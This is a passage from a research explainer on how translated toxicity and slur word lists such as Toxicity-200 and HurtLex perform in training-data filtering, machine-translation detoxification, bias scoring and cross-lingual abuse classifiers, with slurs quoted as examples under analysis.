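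Splitting words into pieces can also hide a listed word from a filter. The same researchers tried to stop SeamlessM4T from writing the Catalan word *porqueria* ("filth") by banning the sequence of pieces *por*, *quer* and *ia*. The model still wrote the word, because the ban did not cover other splits, such as *por*, *qu* and *eria*. A filter that compares pieces can likewise miss a word if SentencePiece splits it differently in the list and in the text.

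Spaces don't solve the problem in every language. Korean puts spaces between phrases but attaches small grammatical words to nouns, so *babo* ("fool") becomes *baboneun* when it is the topic of a sentence. A filter that looks for *babo* as a separate word would miss it.

Word splitting was also why Costa-jussà and colleagues left 27 languages out of their study. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words. But most of the 27, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, do, so a lack of spaces can't explain all the exclusions.

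A likely cause is the way these scripts write vowels. In Hindi, many vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and some common programming tools treat these signs as punctuation. Software that splits text at these signs would cut the final vowel off *gadhā* ("donkey") and could break longer words into pieces. The researchers don't say whether this happened. This explanation would fit the earlier Jigsaw test, in which Meta's lists did worst in Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi. *No Language Left Behind* attributes those results partly to poor word splitting, and the later study excluded all five languages, along with 22 others.

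Misspellings and mixed scripts cause similar trouble for trained classifiers, so some now process single characters or bytes, the small units in which computers store text. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, the newer version of Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, does this.

Barrault and colleagues excluded far fewer languages and kept Bengali, Hindi and Thai. They name word splitting and context-dependent entries as the two main causes of false alarms. Splitting errors may have added to the high false-alarm share on FLEURS, but they can't explain why the share was so much lower on HolisticBias, where the researchers used the same matching method.

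Costa-jussà and colleagues left two more languages out of the earlier study, Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, and Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines. They considered both lists too inaccurate to use because many entries were words that are toxic only in some contexts. Igbo distinguishes many words by tone, which writers usually leave unmarked, so *ike* can mean "strength" or "buttocks". A list that included *ike* for "buttocks" would also flag it wherever it meant "strength".

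Barrault and colleagues also left out Igbo, along with Burmese, Nepali and Assamese, because the lists for all four flagged too much. Neither paper gives a native speaker's count of false alarms for any of these languages, so the published rates exclude some of the lists most likely to flag harmless text.

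## What happens when a faulty list is built into a safety filter?

The harm a list does depends partly on how much of the text is toxic. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 sentences, 1% of which are toxic. The list catches 24% of the toxic sentences, about the share that Toxicity-200 caught in the RTP-LX test, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter then flags 2,400 toxic sentences and 4,950 harmless ones, a precision of about 33%, and misses the other 7,600 toxic sentences.

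Each row of the table changes one thing in this example.

| Change | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 4,950 | 33% |
| Only 0.1% of the sentences are toxic | 240 | 4,995 | 5% |
| 10% of the sentences are toxic | 24,000 | 4,500 | 84% |
| The list catches 48% of toxic sentences | 4,800 | 4,950 | 49% |
| The list flags 0.25% of harmless sentences | 2,400 | 2,475 | 49% |
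| One wrong phrase flags another 1% of harmless sentences | 2,400 | 14,850 | 14% |

The last row shows the effect a single bad entry can have if it is a common phrase, such as the Bulgarian for "with the exception of", which Osenova found in HurtLex.

The false alarm rate rises when a filter discards a whole page for one match. If every harmless sentence has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page of 40 sentences has an 18% chance of at least one, and a page of 100 sentences has a 39% chance. The true figures would be lower because false alarms cluster in practice. A page about foxes, for example, will repeat the word for "vixen". But long pages are still more likely than short ones to contain a listed word.

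### Training data

Many developers clean their training data with the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which was made by the photo agency Shutterstock. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company also invited users to add words, particularly in languages other than English, so the foreign lists depend on whoever chose to contribute. When the list wrongly blocks a search suggestion, users can still type the rest of the word themselves, but a wrong match in training data can remove a whole document.

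C4, a large collection of English web pages from April 2019, leaves out every page that contains any word from this list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. Filtering with the list had removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion), so the removed documents were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. Some kinds of offensive page may be long, but the difference could also arise because long pages often contain a listed word by chance.

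Dodge and colleagues also found that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of text in dialects such as African American English, and of text about LGBTQ+ people. Both the list and the pages were in English, so translation did not cause these losses. A translated list can cause the same losses and add translation errors.

The multilingual version of C4, called mC4, follows the same rule, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). mC4 covers about a hundred languages, but Shutterstock's collection has lists for fewer than thirty, so most of them had no list of their own.

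#### Meta's lists in Google's data

The clearest evidence about translated lists in training data comes from *MADLAD-400*, by Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023). While cleaning parallel text in 156 languages to train a translation system at Google, they tried Meta's filter for "unmatched toxicity", which flags sentence pairs with toxic words on only one side. In 40 languages, including English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi, the filter flagged more than 3% of the documents.

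The researchers then looked at the text the filter had removed. In Chinese and Korean, much of it was pornography. In most of the other languages, the filter was removing sentences with harmless words that are spelled like toxic ones. They called the filter "unusable for our purposes in most cases".

The filter flagged translations of the Qur'an in the Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian data because the lists contained words such as *kafir* ("unbeliever"), "mercy" and "purity". *Kafir* is sometimes an insult, so whether it is toxic depends on context. "Mercy" may be listed because the Persian and Urdu word for it is spelled the same as a word for the womb, and Meta's lists include body parts.

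A faulty entry does more harm when a filter compares two languages. If another language's list wrongly includes its word for "mercy", the English word is presumably still not on the English list, so an accurately translated verse containing the word appears toxic on only one side. The filter then discards a good training example.

Religious text also makes up much of what is available online in many small languages. Kudugunta and colleagues looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages from a separate collection of web pages. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and pornography in only 10. They could not read most of the languages, so these counts are rough. Still, the counts suggest that a list with a few wrong religious words could remove more good text than pornography from the text in many of these languages.

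For Mandarin web pages, where pornography was a serious problem, the researchers wrote their own list after reading through the data. It removed 17% of the documents and 56% of the file size. They don't report how many of the removed documents were harmless, but they chose strings likely to occur in pornography, which is a better starting point than a general list of rude words.

#### One match or many

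A list written in the language it filters can be just as strict. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose training data excluded every document containing a listed word. The list includes *zak*, which means "bag" but is also an insult, and *pleuritis*, the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs. The model's developer knew that some entries were ambiguous and accepted the losses because the project was further training an existing model on high-quality text. A model trained from scratch needs more text, so the losses would harm it more. The developer planned to refine the list and add other measures, such as automatic classification.

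Other developers require more than one match. *WebCode2M* (2024), a collection of web pages for training models to write website code, used Shutterstock's multilingual list and a second list, but removed a page only if it had more than 20 matches. Its developers reasoned that normal pages may contain a few bad words, while adult sites contain many. A high threshold protects well against scattered false alarms, but less well when a page is about something whose name is wrongly on the list. For example, a long recipe collection could easily mention mozzarella more than 20 times.

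*List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, the unofficial successor to Shutterstock's list, also advises against relying on it alone. It recommends using matches as one quality signal among several, or as material for building a trained filter. It keeps 51 doubtful words in a separate file, with labels such as "medical", "religious" and "various meanings".

More recently, *From Data to Device* also set a threshold for its German-focused model, and the Apertus developers trained classifiers. A filter can also ignore a page's words and check its address instead. OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual collection described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), bases its adult-content filter on a list of about 3.7 million website addresses, originally meant for schools. The list needs no translation, but it includes some sites where users post all kinds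 of content, and it can't catch an adult site that nobody has reported or found.

#### Do models trained on filtered text recognise abuse less well?

El Attar and colleagues argue that removing toxic text before training a language model, as developers often do, may make the model worse at recognising profanity and abuse. This is plausible, because a model can hardly learn what a slur means if a filter has removed most of the pages that use or discuss it. A faulty list would make the damage uneven, since the filter would remove text containing the listed insults but keep text containing local ones that the translator missed.

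The experiments don't directly test the effect of filtering, because they didn't compare models trained with and without toxic text. Instead, they had two OpenAI models rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language, with and without a note saying which listed words each sentence contained. With the note, GPT-3.5-turbo's score for removing toxicity rose from 0.59 to 0.75, as one would expect if it had been overlooking some insults. The score for the newer GPT-4.1-mini fell from 0.82 to 0.74, so it evidently didn't need the note to find the toxic wording. Its overall result still improved because its rewrites stayed closer to the original sentences.

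### Machine translation output

Training-data filters act before a model exists. Developers can also use a list to prevent added toxicity while a translation system is working. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues built such a method, called MinTox, around the Toxicity-200 lists. It works in four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. The software checks the translation against the list for the target language. If nothing matches, the translation stands.
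3. If something matches, the software checks the source sentence against the list for the source language. If that also contains a listed word, the translation stands, because the insult may be a faithful translation.
4. If the source has no listed word, the system translates the sentence again and may not use the word that matched.

Translation software builds several candidate translations at once and keeps the best ones as it goes, a method called beam search. In the fourth step, MinTox drops any candidate as soon as the forbidden word appears in it.

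A fault in either list can cause this procedure to fail. If the target list contains a harmless word, the system must replace a correct translation with another word. If the source list lacks an insult, the system treats a faithful translation of that insult as added toxicity and replaces it with a milder word. If the target list lacks an insult, the system does not intervene when that insult appears in a translation.

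#### How well it works

MinTox cut the share of translations with a listed word from 0.407% to 0.030% on the HolisticBias sentences and from 0.592% to 0.033% on the more formal FLORES-200 sentences. A large drop was likely, since the researchers measured toxicity with the same lists they used to forbid words.

Native speakers confirmed most of the improvement on HolisticBias. Before MinTox, 826 of SeamlessM4T's Spanish translations contained real insults. Afterwards, 59 of the flagged translations were still toxic, and the native speaker found another 17 that the list had missed, mostly with *burro*. The total of 76 is a reduction of 91%. Counting only matches with the list gives 93%, from 856 to 63. In Catalan, the number of toxic translations fell from 231 to 22. The annotators also wrote the paper, and they examined only sentences where the first translation had matched the list.

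The result on formal text, from FLORES-200, means much less. *ReSeTOX* reports that the same translation model produced a total of nine translations with listed words across six major languages, and none contained real added toxicity. If other languages are similar, MinTox mostly replaced harmless words in this text. Average translation quality also fell slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

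In one of those nine sentences, a false alarm led to the loss of part of the meaning. The English sentence explains that *Homo erectus* means "upright man". The first French translation kept this explanation, but the translation produced after ReSeTOX intervened did not. The flagged word was probably *homo*, which is also a slur in French.

#### What takes the place of the forbidden word

Forbidding a word doesn't give the system the right word to use instead. The MinTox researchers picked the examples in the table to show the range of results, so the table doesn't show how common each result is. The first four translations are into Catalan and the last is into Russian.

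| English | First translation | Translation with the word forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| "Plump father" | "Stupid father" | "Sturdy father" |
| "Swole women" (muscular women) | "Crazy women" | "Women" |
| "Hearing-impaired girl" | "Shitty girl" | *noia de l'herring*, which is nonsense |
| "Hunky grandma" | "Idiot grandma" | *àvia burra*, "donkey grandma", meaning a stupid one |
| "Shaggy spouses" | "Whores spouses" | The same insult with a different case ending |

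The last two rows result from gaps in the lists. The Catalan list presumably lacks *burra*, and the Russian list has one form of the word for "whore" but not the form the system chose next. In both cases the software records a success even though the reader still sees an insult.

The researchers also tried forbidding the entire list during the second translation. On a development set of formal sentences, this reduced matches in translations out of English from 0.176% to 0.080%, but also lowered BLEU from 24.92 to 23.89. Some of that loss may come from context-dependent entries, since the system could no longer use listed words even in their harmless senses. The researchers chose to forbid only the matched word because doing so takes less computation.

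MinTox is less effective for spoken translations. When SeamlessM4T translated formal English speech into speech in other languages, MinTox reduced the share of translations containing listed words by only about 25%, compared with 83% for written translations. SeamlessM4T produces text first and then converts it to speech, and MinTox controls only the text. The researchers also had to transcribe the speech to check it, so transcription errors may account for some of the remaining matches.

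#### Deleting the words instead

*ReSeTOX* presents a method that adjusts the model during translation, and compares it with the simplest alternative, which is to delete every listed word from the finished translation. When the method detects a toxic word, it slightly changes the model's internal calculations to make less toxic continuations more likely while keeping the translation close to what the model would otherwise have written.

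Deletion can leave sentences such as *Hola soy un abuelo sin* ("Hello I am a grandfather without"). The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Higher perplexity usually means less natural text.

| Language | Original translation | With ReSeTOX | With listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 147 | 259 | 660 |
| Portuguese | 234 | 340 | 856 |
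| French | 106 | 183 | 410 |
| Arabic | 385 | 778 | 2,729 |
| Indonesian | 581 | 962 | 1,488 |

Deletion made the text less natural, raising perplexity by a factor of 2.6 in Indonesian and 7.1 in Arabic. The paper's main text gives a range of 2.5 to 4, but its own figures for Spanish and Arabic are higher. ReSeTOX also raised perplexity, but by a factor of about two at most.

ReSeTOX removed fewer listed words than MinTox, but its evaluation has an advantage in six languages, where the researchers checked the results with Detoxify, a trained classifier, as well as with Meta's lists. When the lists guided the method, listed words fell by 65.8% and the classifier's toxicity score fell by 58.9%. The similar drops suggest that the method reduced toxicity and did not just swap listed insults for unlisted ones. For the other 158 languages, the researchers knew of no suitable classifier and had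 to use the lists both to guide the method and to judge it.

### Scores for language models

Researchers also use lists to measure how offensive a language model is. The best-known score of this kind is HONEST, from Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*. The model completes neutral sentences such as "The woman dreams of being ___", and the software looks up the completions in HurtLex. The score is the number of hurtful completions divided by the number of all completions:

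HONEST = hurtful completions ÷ (number of sentences × completions per sentence)

For example, 750 sentences with 20 completions each give 15,000 completions. If 504 of them are in HurtLex, the score is 0.0336, or 3.36%. In the original test of six languages, Nozza and colleagues found hurtful words in 4.3% of completions.

Developers use the score for new models too. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which presents models for writing code, reports it alongside other tests of harmful output. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits HurtLex with making the evaluation objective and reproducible, but warns that the score depends on the lexicon's coverage and cultural fit. The score is reproducible because anyone using the same list will get the same number, but it is objective only if the list is right.

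Including a harmless word in HurtLex raises the score, and omitting an insult lowers it. Mangled entries like "apple parquet" have almost no effect, because models rarely write them. The Czech audit did not count how many of the correct Czech words are harmless, so it provides little evidence about whether Czech scores are too high.

#### Comparing languages

*Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025), a study of bias against marginalised groups, found much higher HONEST scores in English than in Arabic or German. It then examined HurtLex and found that the Arabic and German lists contained some English words and lacked local insults. The table shows the size of each list and the scores of two multilingual models.

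| Language | Entries in HurtLex | Bloom-7b1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (UK) | 3,360 | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| Standard Arabic | 1,147 | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| German | 2,043 | 1.4% | 3.2% |

List size can't be the whole explanation, because German has more entries than Arabic but lower scores. The researchers also mention that completions in both languages were more often unrelated to the sentence, which would also lower the scores.

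The same paper cites older scores for GPT-2, which averaged 16.7 in English and 9.2 in Italian. HurtLex began in Italian, so the Italian list should be one of the best, and bad translation can't explain every gap between English and other languages. The English models may really have been more offensive, or the English list may contain more words with harmless uses.

Martinková and colleagues compared their results for Czech, Slovak and Polish models with earlier results for Scandinavian ones. Their highest score was 0.132, against 0.0495 for the Scandinavian models, and they concluded that the West Slavic models performed up to twice as badly. But each language had its own version of HurtLex, and nobody checked how many of the matches in either study were really hurtful. The higher scores could therefore come from worse models or from lists with more harmless words.

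Scores also depend on completion length, because a longer completion has more chances to contain a listed word. The Scandinavian study scored single words, the study of Arabic and German allowed up to 20 tokens, and the StarCoder 2 developers allowed up to 50, so scores from these studies are not comparable even within English.

#### Comparing groups within a language

A comparison within one language is safer, because the same list applies to every group. It can still mislead if the list covers some kinds of insult better than others. In Czech and Slovak, Martinková and colleagues found more hurtful completions for men than for women, and traced this to words about violence, death and sickness. The Czech completions for "My son is ___" included "murderer", which is hurtful, and "sick", which usually isn't.

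Grammar may add to the difference. HurtLex was built from dictionary forms, and the dictionary form of a Czech adjective is masculine. If the list lacks the feminine form, the software counts the insult when a model applies it to a man but misses it when the model applies it to a woman.

*Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022) tested nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models. Offensive words related to homosexuality made up 0.37% of the completions, compared with 1.14% in the languages of the original HONEST study, and the Norwegian models produced none. The researchers attribute such differences to culture, but they report that the Norwegian HurtLex list contains ambiguous and wrong words and lacks terms specific to Scandinavia. If the common Norwegian insults for gay people are not on the list, the count would be zero even if the models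 produced them.

A model can also score low because it hardly works. Two of the nine models returned mostly punctuation and other nonsense, and they had the lowest scores on the longest set of completions.

The researchers also translated the completed sentences into English and scored them with Perspective API. With HurtLex, the average share of hurtful completions was higher for women in five models and for men in four, often by a tiny margin. With Perspective, sentences about women scored as more toxic in all nine. Trained classifiers have biases of their own, and Perspective scored whole sentences, so this difference doesn't prove HurtLex was wrong. But someone who used only the list could have concluded that most of these models treated men and women about equally.

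### Online moderation

Large platforms also use slur lists, but those lists are usually not translations. Meta's regional teams write a separate list for each market. The best-documented mistakes with these lists involve words that really are slurs in the list's language.

In Myanmar, Buddhist nationalists use *kalar* as a slur against Muslims. The same syllables occur in ordinary Burmese words, including those for "chair" and a kind of split pea. In 2017, after Facebook began to remove the slur, users complained that it was also deleting harmless posts. That June, the company acknowledged that it had struggled to enforce the rule correctly, mainly because context is hard to understand. Burmese is written without spaces between words, so software can't easily tell the slur from a longer word that contains it.

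In Colombia, Facebook removed a video of protesters who called the president *marica*, a word on its list of slurs. Many Colombians also use the word casually among friends. In September 2021 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal. It agreed that the word was on the list, but said the company should have made an exception because the protest was newsworthy.

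In June 2022, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post that moderators had removed. The post, from an account about queer life in Arab culture, showed pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men and explained that the account wanted to reclaim them. Meta's rules allow slurs for that purpose. The Board called the removal a clear error and asked Meta to explain publicly how it compiles its slur lists for each market.

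Better translation would not have prevented any of these removals. In the Burmese case, avoiding the mistake required identifying where a word ended and what it meant in the post. In the other two cases, the slur was there, but Meta mishandled its use in a protest and in a discussion of the word itself.

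## Do translated lists improve abuse detection in other languages?

The checks of HurtLex in Greek, Bulgarian and Czech covered only its entries, so they don't show whether the list improves detection. Even an imperfect list may help a trained classifier, because the classifier can learn which matches matter and weigh them against the rest of the post. To test this, researchers need to run the same classifier with and without the list on posts that people have labelled.

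### What matching alone achieves

*RTP-LX* and *MuTox* both tested Toxicity-200 and found that matching text against the list did poorly on its own. The TextDetox competition includes a baseline that deletes every listed word from a toxic sentence, but this doesn't test detection, because all the sentences are toxic and the organisers judge the result as a rewrite.

Bassignana and colleagues searched for HurtLex words in about 6,000 Italian tweets about immigrants and ethnic minorities, which annotators had labelled for hate speech, aggressiveness and offensiveness. They counted which words occurred but did not calculate precision or recall. Words for crime and immoral behaviour made up 45% of the total, and ethnic slurs only 7%. The paper describes these figures as shares of messages, but the figures for all 17 categories add up to almost exactly 100%, so they are more likely shares of all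 matches.

Words like *ladro* ("thief") and *terrorismo* were less common in the more aggressive, offensive or hateful tweets, while *bastardo* was more common in the more offensive ones. So a filter that treated all entries alike would probably flag many tweets that mention crime without being hateful. The main argument for using HurtLex in a classifier is that the classifier could learn to give more weight to the list's category of derogatory words than to its category of crimes.

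### The IberEval 2018 competition

HurtLex's makers support that argument with a competition result. At IberEval 2018, teams built software to identify misogynous tweets in English and Spanish. A University of Turin team won in both languages with the system described in *14-ExLab@UniTo for AMI at IberEval2018* (Pamungkas, Cignarella and colleagues, 2018). The team trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on about 3,300 labelled tweets in each language. The classifiers could use the words of the tweet, its hashtags and emojis, and matches with several word lists. One list was HurtLex, from which the team picked five categories related to hatred of women, such as words about prostitution.

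The team submitted five runs per language, each using a different combination of features. The table gives the share of tweets that the runs classified correctly.

| Run | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| With the five selected HurtLex categories | 0.898 | 0.815 |
| Best of the team's other runs | 0.913 | 0.812 |
| With the features that worked best in the other language | 0.824 | 0.536 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.784 | 0.767 |

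Pamungkas and colleagues credit the English win to other features, including swearwords from an English online dictionary, a small set of sexist slurs and a list of words for women. A rival team describes the winning system in much the same way in *Detecting Hate Speech Against Women in English Tweets*. In Spanish, the run with the selected HurtLex categories won, but the test set had 831 tweets, so it beat the team's next best run by only two or three tweets. Another Spanish run, which the team used to show that not all HurtLex categories help, scored 0.809. The competition is therefore weak evidence for HurtLex in Spanish and none in English.

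The third row of the table matters more for translated lists, because the team translated its English word lists into Spanish with Google Translate. Half of the test tweets were misogynous, so the Spanish classifier's score with the features that worked best in English was little better than guessing. Bad translations may be part of the reason, but the whole set of features changed, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. The researchers conclude that plain words, hashtags and emojis carry over between languages better than features designed for one task.

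Even a perfect translation might not have added much. *Automatic Expansion of Lexicons for Multilingual Misogyny Detection* describes a classifier for EVALITA 2018, a similar competition with Italian tweets. The classifier used ten categories of De Mauro's original Italian list, so there were no translation errors. Its accuracy was 0.822, or 0.824 after software added related words to the list, compared with 0.830 for the organisers' baseline. The system in *CrotoneMilano for AMI at Evalita2018* came second on the same task using only n-grams, which are short sequences taken from the tweets. The first paper reports no run without the list, so the list may still have helped that classifier a little.

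### Adding HurtLex to cross-lingual classifiers

A translated list should be most useful in a language without labelled posts, where a classifier has to learn from another language. Pamungkas and Patti (2019), in *Cross-domain and Cross-lingual Abusive Language Detection*, tested this in English, Spanish, Italian and German. They trained a classifier on tweets in one language and tested it on tweets in another. They translated every tweet with Google Translate, so that one half of the classifier processed the original language and the other half processed the target language. They then added the words' HurtLex categories to both halves and changed nothing else, which makes this the most direct test of the list.

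The first experiment tested the detection of misogynous tweets in three languages. The table gives F1 scores for the misogynous class. The last column is the score of a filter that flags every tweet, calculated from the share of misogynous tweets in each test set.

| Trained on | Tested on | Without HurtLex | With HurtLex | Flagging every tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | English | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.630 |
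| Spanish | English | 0.620 | 0.635 | 0.630 |
| English | Italian | 0.484 | 0.497 | 0.677 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.506 | 0.660 | 0.677 |
| English | Spanish | 0.670 | 0.687 | 0.666 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.610 | 0.637 | 0.666 |

HurtLex raised five of the six scores, and the average gain across all six pairs was 0.033. Most of that gain came from the classifier trained on Spanish and tested on Italian. Without that pair, the average gain was only 0.008.

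Only two of the six classifiers with HurtLex had a higher F1 score than a filter that flags everything. This comparison makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because F1 rewards heavy flagging when half of the tweets are misogynous. The Spanish-trained classifier with HurtLex correctly classified about 66% of the Italian tweets, compared with 60% without the list and 51% for flagging everything. Adding the list raised its recall from 0.387 to 0.654 and lowered its precision only slightly.

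The list may produce such gains by restoring insults that machine translation loses. In the English tweets, Google Translate left "skank" untranslated in Italian and turned "hoe", slang for a promiscuous woman, into *azada*, the Spanish word for the garden tool. A classifier trained on such translations has fewer real Italian or Spanish insults to learn from, and HurtLex contains many of them.

In the second experiment, the training and test tweets also contained different kinds of abuse, such as hatred of immigrants in one and general insults in the other. HurtLex raised the score in 7 of 12 language pairs. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.163, for a classifier trained on Italian and tested on English, to a loss of 0.105, for one trained on Spanish and tested on German. All three classifiers tested on English improved, but only one of the three tested on Italian did. If translation errors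 were the main limit on HurtLex's usefulness, Italian should have gained the most, since the list was written in Italian.

The list helped more consistently when the language stayed the same. In tests within English, where only the kind of abuse changed, it raised the neural classifier's score in 10 of 12 pairs. Pamungkas and Patti give one score for each setting and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

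#### The capsule network

In *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Jiang and Zubiaga (2021) used the same misogyny tweets but a different design, a capsule network, which is a neural network that keeps more information about the order and position of words than some simpler designs do. They added lexicon knowledge by adjusting the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word's meaning) so that listed words moved closer to related ones. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for misogynous and harmless tweets.

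| Trained on | Tested on | Without lexicons | With lexicons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | English | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| English | Spanish | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Italian | English | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| English | Italian | 0.584 | 0.519 |

Two pairs improved, three hardly changed, and the last lost more than the other five gained combined. Jiang and Zubiaga think the Italian lexicons were probably too limited. That explanation is doubtful for HurtLex, because its Italian version is the original. But they added HurtLex together with a general multilingual list of negative words, so the second list may have caused the loss, and HurtLex alone might have done better or worse.

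The paper also reports that the capsule network with lexicons beat Pamungkas and Patti's system on all six pairs. That comparison is unsound because the scores the paper lists for the older system are identical to the published F1 scores for the misogynous class, while its own scores are averages over both classes.

A stricter test of translation would compare one classifier's results on the same posts when it uses a translated list and when it uses a list written by native speakers. Neither study makes this comparison, so they can show whether HurtLex helps but not how much its translation errors weaken detection.

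### HurtBERT

For *HurtBERT*, Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues (2020) added HurtLex to BERT, a Google language model that was then the standard starting point for abuse classifiers. They tested it only on English data. The English HurtLex was translated from Italian, so this is still a test of a translated list, but in the language where classifiers need such help least.

The experiments used six collections of labelled tweets, and each result is the average of five runs. When the training and test tweets came from the same collection, the better of the two methods raised macro-F1 by about 0.03 on two collections and by less than 0.01 on two others. It lowered the score very slightly on the remaining two, where BERT already scored above 0.9.

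Results were less predictable when the test tweets came from another collection. After training on tweets about racism and sexism, the version with HurtLex did better on every test set, with a gain of 0.056 on one of them. After training on HatEval, a collection about hatred of women and immigrants, the HurtLex version did worse on all five other collections. A developer without labelled posts from the target site can't predict whether HurtLex will improve or worsen detection there.

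The researchers read some of the tweets that only the version with HurtLex had classified correctly. Many contained a harmless swearword, such as a joke in which the writer calls herself "bitch". Koufakou and colleagues suggest that the list helps BERT avoid false alarms on such tweets by giving it a steadier representation of offensive words, which BERT tends to treat as offensive whatever the context. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

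### Using HurtLex as a dictionary

For *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021) searched Twitter for hateful terms and collected 30 million tweets in English and 10 million each in Spanish and Italian. From these they made word embeddings for each language, which represent words used in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers. They then used pairs of corresponding HurtLex words to align the three sets of embeddings, so that a classifier trained in one language can classify text in another.

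HurtLex supplied slang that a general dictionary lacked. For one vulgar English word for the female genitals, the general dictionary gave two Spanish equivalents, while HurtLex gave eleven, including *conejo* ("rabbit") and *almeja* ("clam"). A filter that matched such words exactly would raise many false alarms, but they don't cause this problem in a dictionary used only to help align two languages.

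Classifiers built on these embeddings scored highest in four of six cross-lingual tests, where they beat multilingual BERT, a version of BERT for 104 languages, by about 1 to 4 points out of 100. In the other two tests, multilingual BERT led by 0.4 and 3.9 points. When the training and test tweets were in the same language, these classifiers never scored highest. The gains can't all be credited to HurtLex, because the embeddings also came from tweets chosen for their hateful vocabulary, and the researchers did not try aligning the same embeddings with an ordinary dictionary.

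The new embeddings also showed that a word's hateful use can differ from its dictionary meaning. In general-purpose embeddings, the closest words to the Italian *migranti* are "migrants" in English and *migrantes* in Spanish. In the new embeddings, which were made from hateful tweets, they are "illegals" and *palestinos* ("Palestinians"). *Migrantes* is a correct translation of *migranti*, but it seems to be used differently in these tweets. To find a word with the same hateful use, a translator would have to know whom people attack in each country.

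These examples need some caution because Arango and colleagues chose a few words by hand to illustrate the pattern, and two words can appear in similar contexts without being equivalent. The same embeddings paired the Spanish *gitano* ("Gypsy") with "portuguese" in English, which may be noise, and matched the English "muslims" with its ordinary Spanish and Italian translations.

### Swearing that classifiers mistake for hate

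The best evidence of failed transfer between languages comes from *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021). "Zero-shot" means that the classifier was trained without labelled posts in the language it must classify. Nozza trained multilingual BERT on tweets about immigrants and, separately, on tweets about women, and measured its performance with macro-F1. She did not test word lists, but her results show what can go wrong when software applies an insult's meaning in one language to another language.

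| Trained on | Tested on | Hatred of immigrants | Hatred of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 0.777 | 0.808 |
| English | Italian | 0.590 | 0.449 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.683 | 0.337 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.630 | 0.839 |
| English | Spanish | 0.633 | 0.546 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.666 | 0.463 |

Classifiers trained on other languages detected hatred of immigrants in Spanish as well as the one trained on Spanish did, but they were far worse at detecting hatred of women in both Spanish and Italian. The classifier trained on Spanish did no better at this in Italian than one that flags every tweet, although the two languages are closely related.

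Nozza traced much of this failure to swearing. Italians say *porca puttana* (literally "pig whore") when something annoys them, as in a tweet about a broken washing machine. The expression literally insults women, but Italians don't use it to attack anyone. Of the 294 Italian test tweets containing it or the similar *porca troia*, the classifier trained on other languages got 9 right, while the one trained on Italian got 291 right. In Spanish, 627 tweets contained *puta* ("whore"), which is also used as an exclamation. The classifier trained on other languages got 58% of them right, compared with 82% for the one trained on Spanish.

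A word list would produce the same error. The exclamation *porca puttana* appeared in 276 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, none of which were misogynous. A filter matching the exact word *puttana* would have flagged all 276, more than half of the harmless tweets in the set. The expression is much more common in this set than in ordinary posts because the organisers collected the tweets partly by searching for such words. But a translator would reasonably put *puttana* on an Italian list, and would find nothing about the exclamation in the English original.

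A few labelled examples in the target language helped a great deal. When Nozza added 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25 of them, to the English and Spanish training tweets, the average score on Italian rose from 0.440 to 0.660. Adding about 29 Spanish tweets raised the Spanish score from 0.603 to 0.702. Most of the gains from HurtLex in the experiments above were far smaller. The models and measures differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that having a native speaker label posts for an hour might help more than relying on a translated list.

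A larger multilingual model, XLM-R, had the same difficulty. It scored above 0.8 at detecting hatred of women when trained on the language it was tested on, and between 0.404 and 0.658 when trained on another. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) also gives language-specific taboo expressions as a reason zero-shot transfer falls short.

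### What newer models have changed

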